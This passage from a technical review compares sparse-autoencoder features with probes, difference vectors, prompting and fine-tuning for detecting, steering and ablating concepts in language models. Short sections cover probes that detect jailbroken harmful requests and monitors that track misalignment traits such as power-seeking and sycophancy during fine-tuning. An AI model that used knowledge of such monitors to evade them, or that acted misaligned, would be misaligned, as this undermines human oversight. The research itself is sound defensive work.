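In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared these methods at two layers each of the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, they drew 500 concepts from the public labels of Gemma Scope features, so every concept came with an SAE feature that supposedly represented it. The other methods learned each concept from 144 short examples, half with the concept and half without. GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples that contained the concept, for less than $0.00006 each.

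The detection test measured how well each method distinguished texts with the concept from texts without it. The texts without it included near misses, which used a related word in a different sense. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a random text with the concept gets a higher reading than a random text without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

In the steering test, the model answered ten everyday instructions per concept while a method tried to work the concept into the answers. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best one on half of the instructions and scored it on the rest. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and being fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

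$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give an overall score of 1.2. A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so a method that forces the concept into nonsensical text scores zero.

The table shows averages over the four layers. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one direction for detection and steering together. LoRA fine-tunes the model on the examples that contain the concept.

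| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference vector | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Classifier that counts words | 0.914 | – |

SAE features did poorly at detection mainly because choosing them by their labels gave the wrong features. Choosing the feature that best separated the 144 examples raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. But this requires labelled examples, which an SAE is supposed to make unnecessary, and counting words scores about the same.

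Better selection of this kind did not improve steering, and the score fell slightly. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, as one would expect from the example with two numbers. Difference vectors were only moderately better than SAE features, winning on 58.7 per cent of concepts with ties counted as half a win. Both methods were far behind prompting.

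Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAE result to the labels, which tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts. The steering test measures how well a method can add a concept. Removing a spurious cue is the opposite task, so a feature that cannot make a model talk about baseball might still be the right one to switch off.

### Do sparse features help a classifier ignore a spurious cue?

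SAE features could plausibly help with classification, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features is less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data than one that takes thousands of numbers as input.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes on 113 yes-or-no classification data sets, such as whether a headline had made the front page or whether a named athlete played basketball. Their SAE probes are logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differs most between the two classes. To measure what SAE probes add for someone who already has the standard tools, they chose the best of five standard methods for each data set by its validation score, then repeated the choice with SAE probes among the candidates.

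Adding SAE probes to the candidate methods did not improve results on average. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was the best candidate on 14 of the 113 data sets, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. They also did not help when training data was scarce or one class was rare. When some training labels were wrong, an SAE probe did no better than logistic regression.

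Earlier work at Anthropic found a small advantage for SAE probes that used features from every token of a text. Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced this on 60 of their data sets. SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2 per cent of data sets when both used only the last token, and on 19.6 per cent when only the SAE probes could use every token. The figure fell to 8.7 per cent when the ordinary probes could also use every token.

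SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on data that differed from the training data, where avoiding accidental patterns should help most. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The best feature scored 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones, because it was never active on the French phrase.

To test whether spurious features caused the losses on new data, they had a language model use the feature labels to rank each probe's eight features by relevance and drop the least relevant. Keeping only the top feature improved the score on new data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. On a third, they concluded that the probe needed all eight. These gains are much smaller than the losses, so the main problem was that even the relevant features were too narrow.

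Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in 2025. They tried to detect harmful requests, including requests disguised by types of jailbreak that were not in the probe's training data. An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on the new jailbreaks. No single SAE feature could fit the training data. About 20 features together fit it, but did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the new data. Training the SAE further on chats closed only about half of the gap.

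The features were missing some of the relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, the probe's score on new data fell by 0.048, or by 0.039 with the SAE trained on chats. They concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research.

They also give several reasons why their original argument may have been wrong. The most relevant is that a dictionary can represent a spurious cue as cleanly as the intended concept. In their data, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless set contained questions, while every harmful example was an instruction. A sparse probe would use that feature, because limiting a classifier to a few features reduces the number of cues it can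 use without favouring the intended ones.

Smith and colleagues noticed the question marks by reading the SAE features, and they corrected such formatting differences before training the probes they reported. The linear probe's score of 0.999 therefore depends partly on the SAE.

### Choosing features by what they do

Arad and colleagues argue that AxBench tested badly chosen features. When they filtered features by the output score described earlier, the remaining features scored 0.546 and 0.470 at the two layers of Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.322 and 0.158 for difference vectors and 0.602 and 0.580 for LoRA. On these numbers, a well-chosen SAE feature clearly beats a difference vector and comes fairly close to fine-tuning, without any labelled examples. Prompting still scores much higher, at about 1.07 on both layers.

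The comparison favors SAE features because their filtered average covers only the concepts they handle well, while the other methods' averages cover all 500. Each AxBench concept belongs to one feature, so discarding a feature also discards its concept. This matters little to someone who needs one effective feature and can choose among many, but it matters a great deal to someone who needs to control a particular concept, who may learn from the filter only that the dictionary has no good feature for it.

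A 2026 reply addresses the labels instead. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled Gemma Scope features with tags that people had put on their posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. They predict that a post has a tag, such as "baseball", when a feature is active on more than a certain share of its tokens, and score the match by

$$F = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{1-\pi_0}{\pi_0}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

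$TP$ is the number of posts where the feature correctly predicts the tag, $FP$ the number where it wrongly predicts the tag, and $FN$ the number of tagged posts it misses. $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag, and $\pi_0$ is a constant set to 0.001. If 5 per cent of posts have the tag, $w$ is about 53, so one false positive counts as much as about 53 misses. The score therefore favours features that are rarely very active on posts without the tag.

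Jørgensen and Hansen kept the 50 best matches per forum, tuned the steering strength for each, and scored the answers as AxBench does. For several forums, the features did about as well as LoRA did in AxBench. Prompting still did better overall, though the features nearly matched it on the rating for including the concept.

This supports the idea that AxBench's labels lowered the scores of SAE features. But the LoRA score was measured on AxBench's own concepts, and the new concepts seem easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. The method also needs a large set of labelled posts, which removes part of the appeal of SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen also filtered features by output score, but removing this filter made only a modest difference, so close agreement with human tags may be enough to find features that steer well.

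### Discovering concepts and acting on them

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept most of the negative results but argue that they come from the wrong kind of task. In AxBench and the probing studies, researchers name a concept and then try to detect it or add it. Peng and colleagues would expect an SAE to do poorly at this. An SAE's reconstruction cannot contain more information than the original activation, so a probe with enough labelled examples has an advantage. Prompting steers well because developers train chat models to follow instructions.

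In other tasks, the researcher is trying to find the concept itself, such as what makes people click on a headline or what a language model represents while doing addition. Even a familiar concept, such as surprise, counts as unknown if the researcher could not have named it as the answer. Researchers cannot prompt for an unknown concept or collect examples of it, but they can check the list of candidates that an SAE provides. Peng and colleagues include spurious cues in existing predictive models among the things an SAE could find.

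This argument fits several cases in earlier sections. Wang and colleagues did not have a "toxic persona" in mind before they compared GPT-4o's features, and Smith and colleagues were not looking for the question marks they found.

However, an ordinary probe can sometimes lead to the same discovery. One of Kantamneni and colleagues' data sets labels texts as written by a person or by ChatGPT. A single SAE feature that responds mainly to full stops scored 0.82 on it, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. When they then ran an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, its output was also highest on punctuation.

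The probe relied mainly on one cue. If a classifier relied on full stops, long words and a certain topic, its highest-scoring passages would tend to combine all three, and a reader might notice only one. An SAE could list the three cues separately. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this advantage in principle, and add the practical advantage that public SAEs already come with labels.

Features also do not inherit mistakes from a data set's labels. Kantamneni and colleagues studied CoLA, a widely used set of sentences that people have labelled as grammatical or not, and found a feature that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text but often did not match the labels. They had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the original label on 25 per cent. On sentences that CoLA had apparently mislabelled, the single feature was more accurate than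 a probe with 128 features, which in turn was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. Logistic regression could also pick out enough mislabelled sentences to expose the problem, but it had learned more of the errors. A probe can learn a spurious cue from its training labels in the same way.

The biography experiment doesn't fit neatly on either side of this distinction, because gender was an easy cue to guess but there was no data to separate it from profession. In the ambiguous set, the difference vector between women and men is the same as the one between nurses and professors.

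For simple cues, though, the examples are easy to get without an SAE. At AxBench's prices, a language model could write a few hundred texts about men and women in all kinds of jobs for a few cents, and deleting gendered words costs even less. SAE features have the greatest advantage for cues that people can recognise but cannot easily write examples of, and none of these comparisons tests such cues.

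### Monitoring with named traits

Discovery may also be less necessary than the GPT-4o case suggests. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) chose seven traits in advance: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence. For each, they built a difference vector from system prompts that called for the trait or its opposite. They then fine-tuned four open models on various data sets, saved a checkpoint every ten steps, and measured how far each checkpoint's average activation had moved along the seven directions.

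A small regression model, fitted on earlier runs, predicted the rate of misaligned answers from these seven numbers. On three new data sets, it missed 4 of the 217 saved versions that were dangerously misaligned and raised 5 false alarms on the 251 that were not. The best regression model using SAE features instead missed 69 and raised 50 false alarms. In most of the dangerous runs, the seven-trait monitor first raised an alarm at the same saved version where the bad behaviour became measurable, so it mainly replaces expensive testing and seldom gives an early warning.

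The SAE result is weak evidence against SAEs in general. Nghiem and colleagues trained their own SAE from scratch with $K = 256$. If $K$ is the dictionary size, the SAE had far fewer features than an activation has dimensions (3,584 or 4,096), while the dictionaries in earlier sections had tens of thousands to millions of features. If $K$ is the number of features active at once, the SAE was much less sparse than usual. In both cases, the regression had at least 256 inputs and was fitted to only 156 saved versions of each model, which makes overfitting likely. They also didn't select features by steering, which was the most useful step for identifying the harmful features in GPT-4o.

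The comparison shows that a short list of sensible guesses can work well. Seven random directions missed 43.9 per cent of the dangerous versions, and seven directions for unrelated qualities such as humour and formality missed 36.9 per cent, so the choice of traits mattered. The method still requires examples of misaligned training runs.

### What removal costs

Steering of any kind tends to damage other abilities. In AxBench, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions with every method tested, including difference vectors. Jørgensen and Hansen, whose results favour SAEs, call feature steering "an exercise in *controlled* damage" and therefore consider it less useful in products. When O'Brien and co-authors steered a chat model with refusal features, it resisted more jailbreaks but scored lower on general benchmarks.

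The best evidence that ablation can be more precise comes from Hoang and colleagues, who gave Gemma-2-2B four tasks to work out from examples in its prompt. The tasks were the trigger-word task from the first section, copying the word that had followed an earlier sequence, completing rules about invented categories, and translating words.

For each task, they selected the features that were active on at least 90 per cent of the examples the model got right, and switched them all off at the last token of the prompt. As a control, they switched off 20 random sets of the same size, matched for how often and how strongly the features were active. The table shows the remaining accuracy in per cent, with the average for the random sets in brackets. Accuracy before ablation was 100 per cent by construction. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the strongest features on each token, while a ReLU SAE,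 the older design, penalises the total strength of the features.

| Task | TopK: features removed | TopK: accuracy | ReLU: features removed | ReLU: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 5 | 65.1 (95.7) | 5 | 95.7 (98.3) |
| Trigger words | 9 | 18.4 (93.6) | 25 | 76.5 (93.4) |
| Invented rules | 22 | 47.1 (95.7) | 78 | 71.3 (94.4) |
| Translation | 14 | 72.9 (98.2) | 27 | 89.9 (98.7) |

Removing the selected features had a larger effect than removing the random ones in every case, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the SAE. Removing 25 ReLU features reduced performance on the trigger-word task much less than removing nine TopK features. A failed ablation may therefore be due more to the SAE's dictionary than to the model.

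A steering benchmark would probably have rated these features useless. Hoang and colleagues selected 239 across the four tasks and three kinds of SAE, and only three had a consistent effect on the output. This makes sense because a feature that helps with copying has to promote a different word each time. AxBench tests whether a feature can push answers towards a fixed concept, so a low score is poor evidence that switching the feature off will have no effect.

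Hoang and colleagues did not try to disable the same abilities by projecting out a difference vector, so their experiment doesn't show whether SAE features work better than the other methods. Switching off random features did no harm, but that doesn't show that switching off the selected features affects only one task. For the TopK SAE, the overlap between the two sets implies that four of the five copying features were also among the nine trigger-word features. Switching off the copying features would therefore probably damage the trigger-word task too, and comparing them only with random features would not reveal this.
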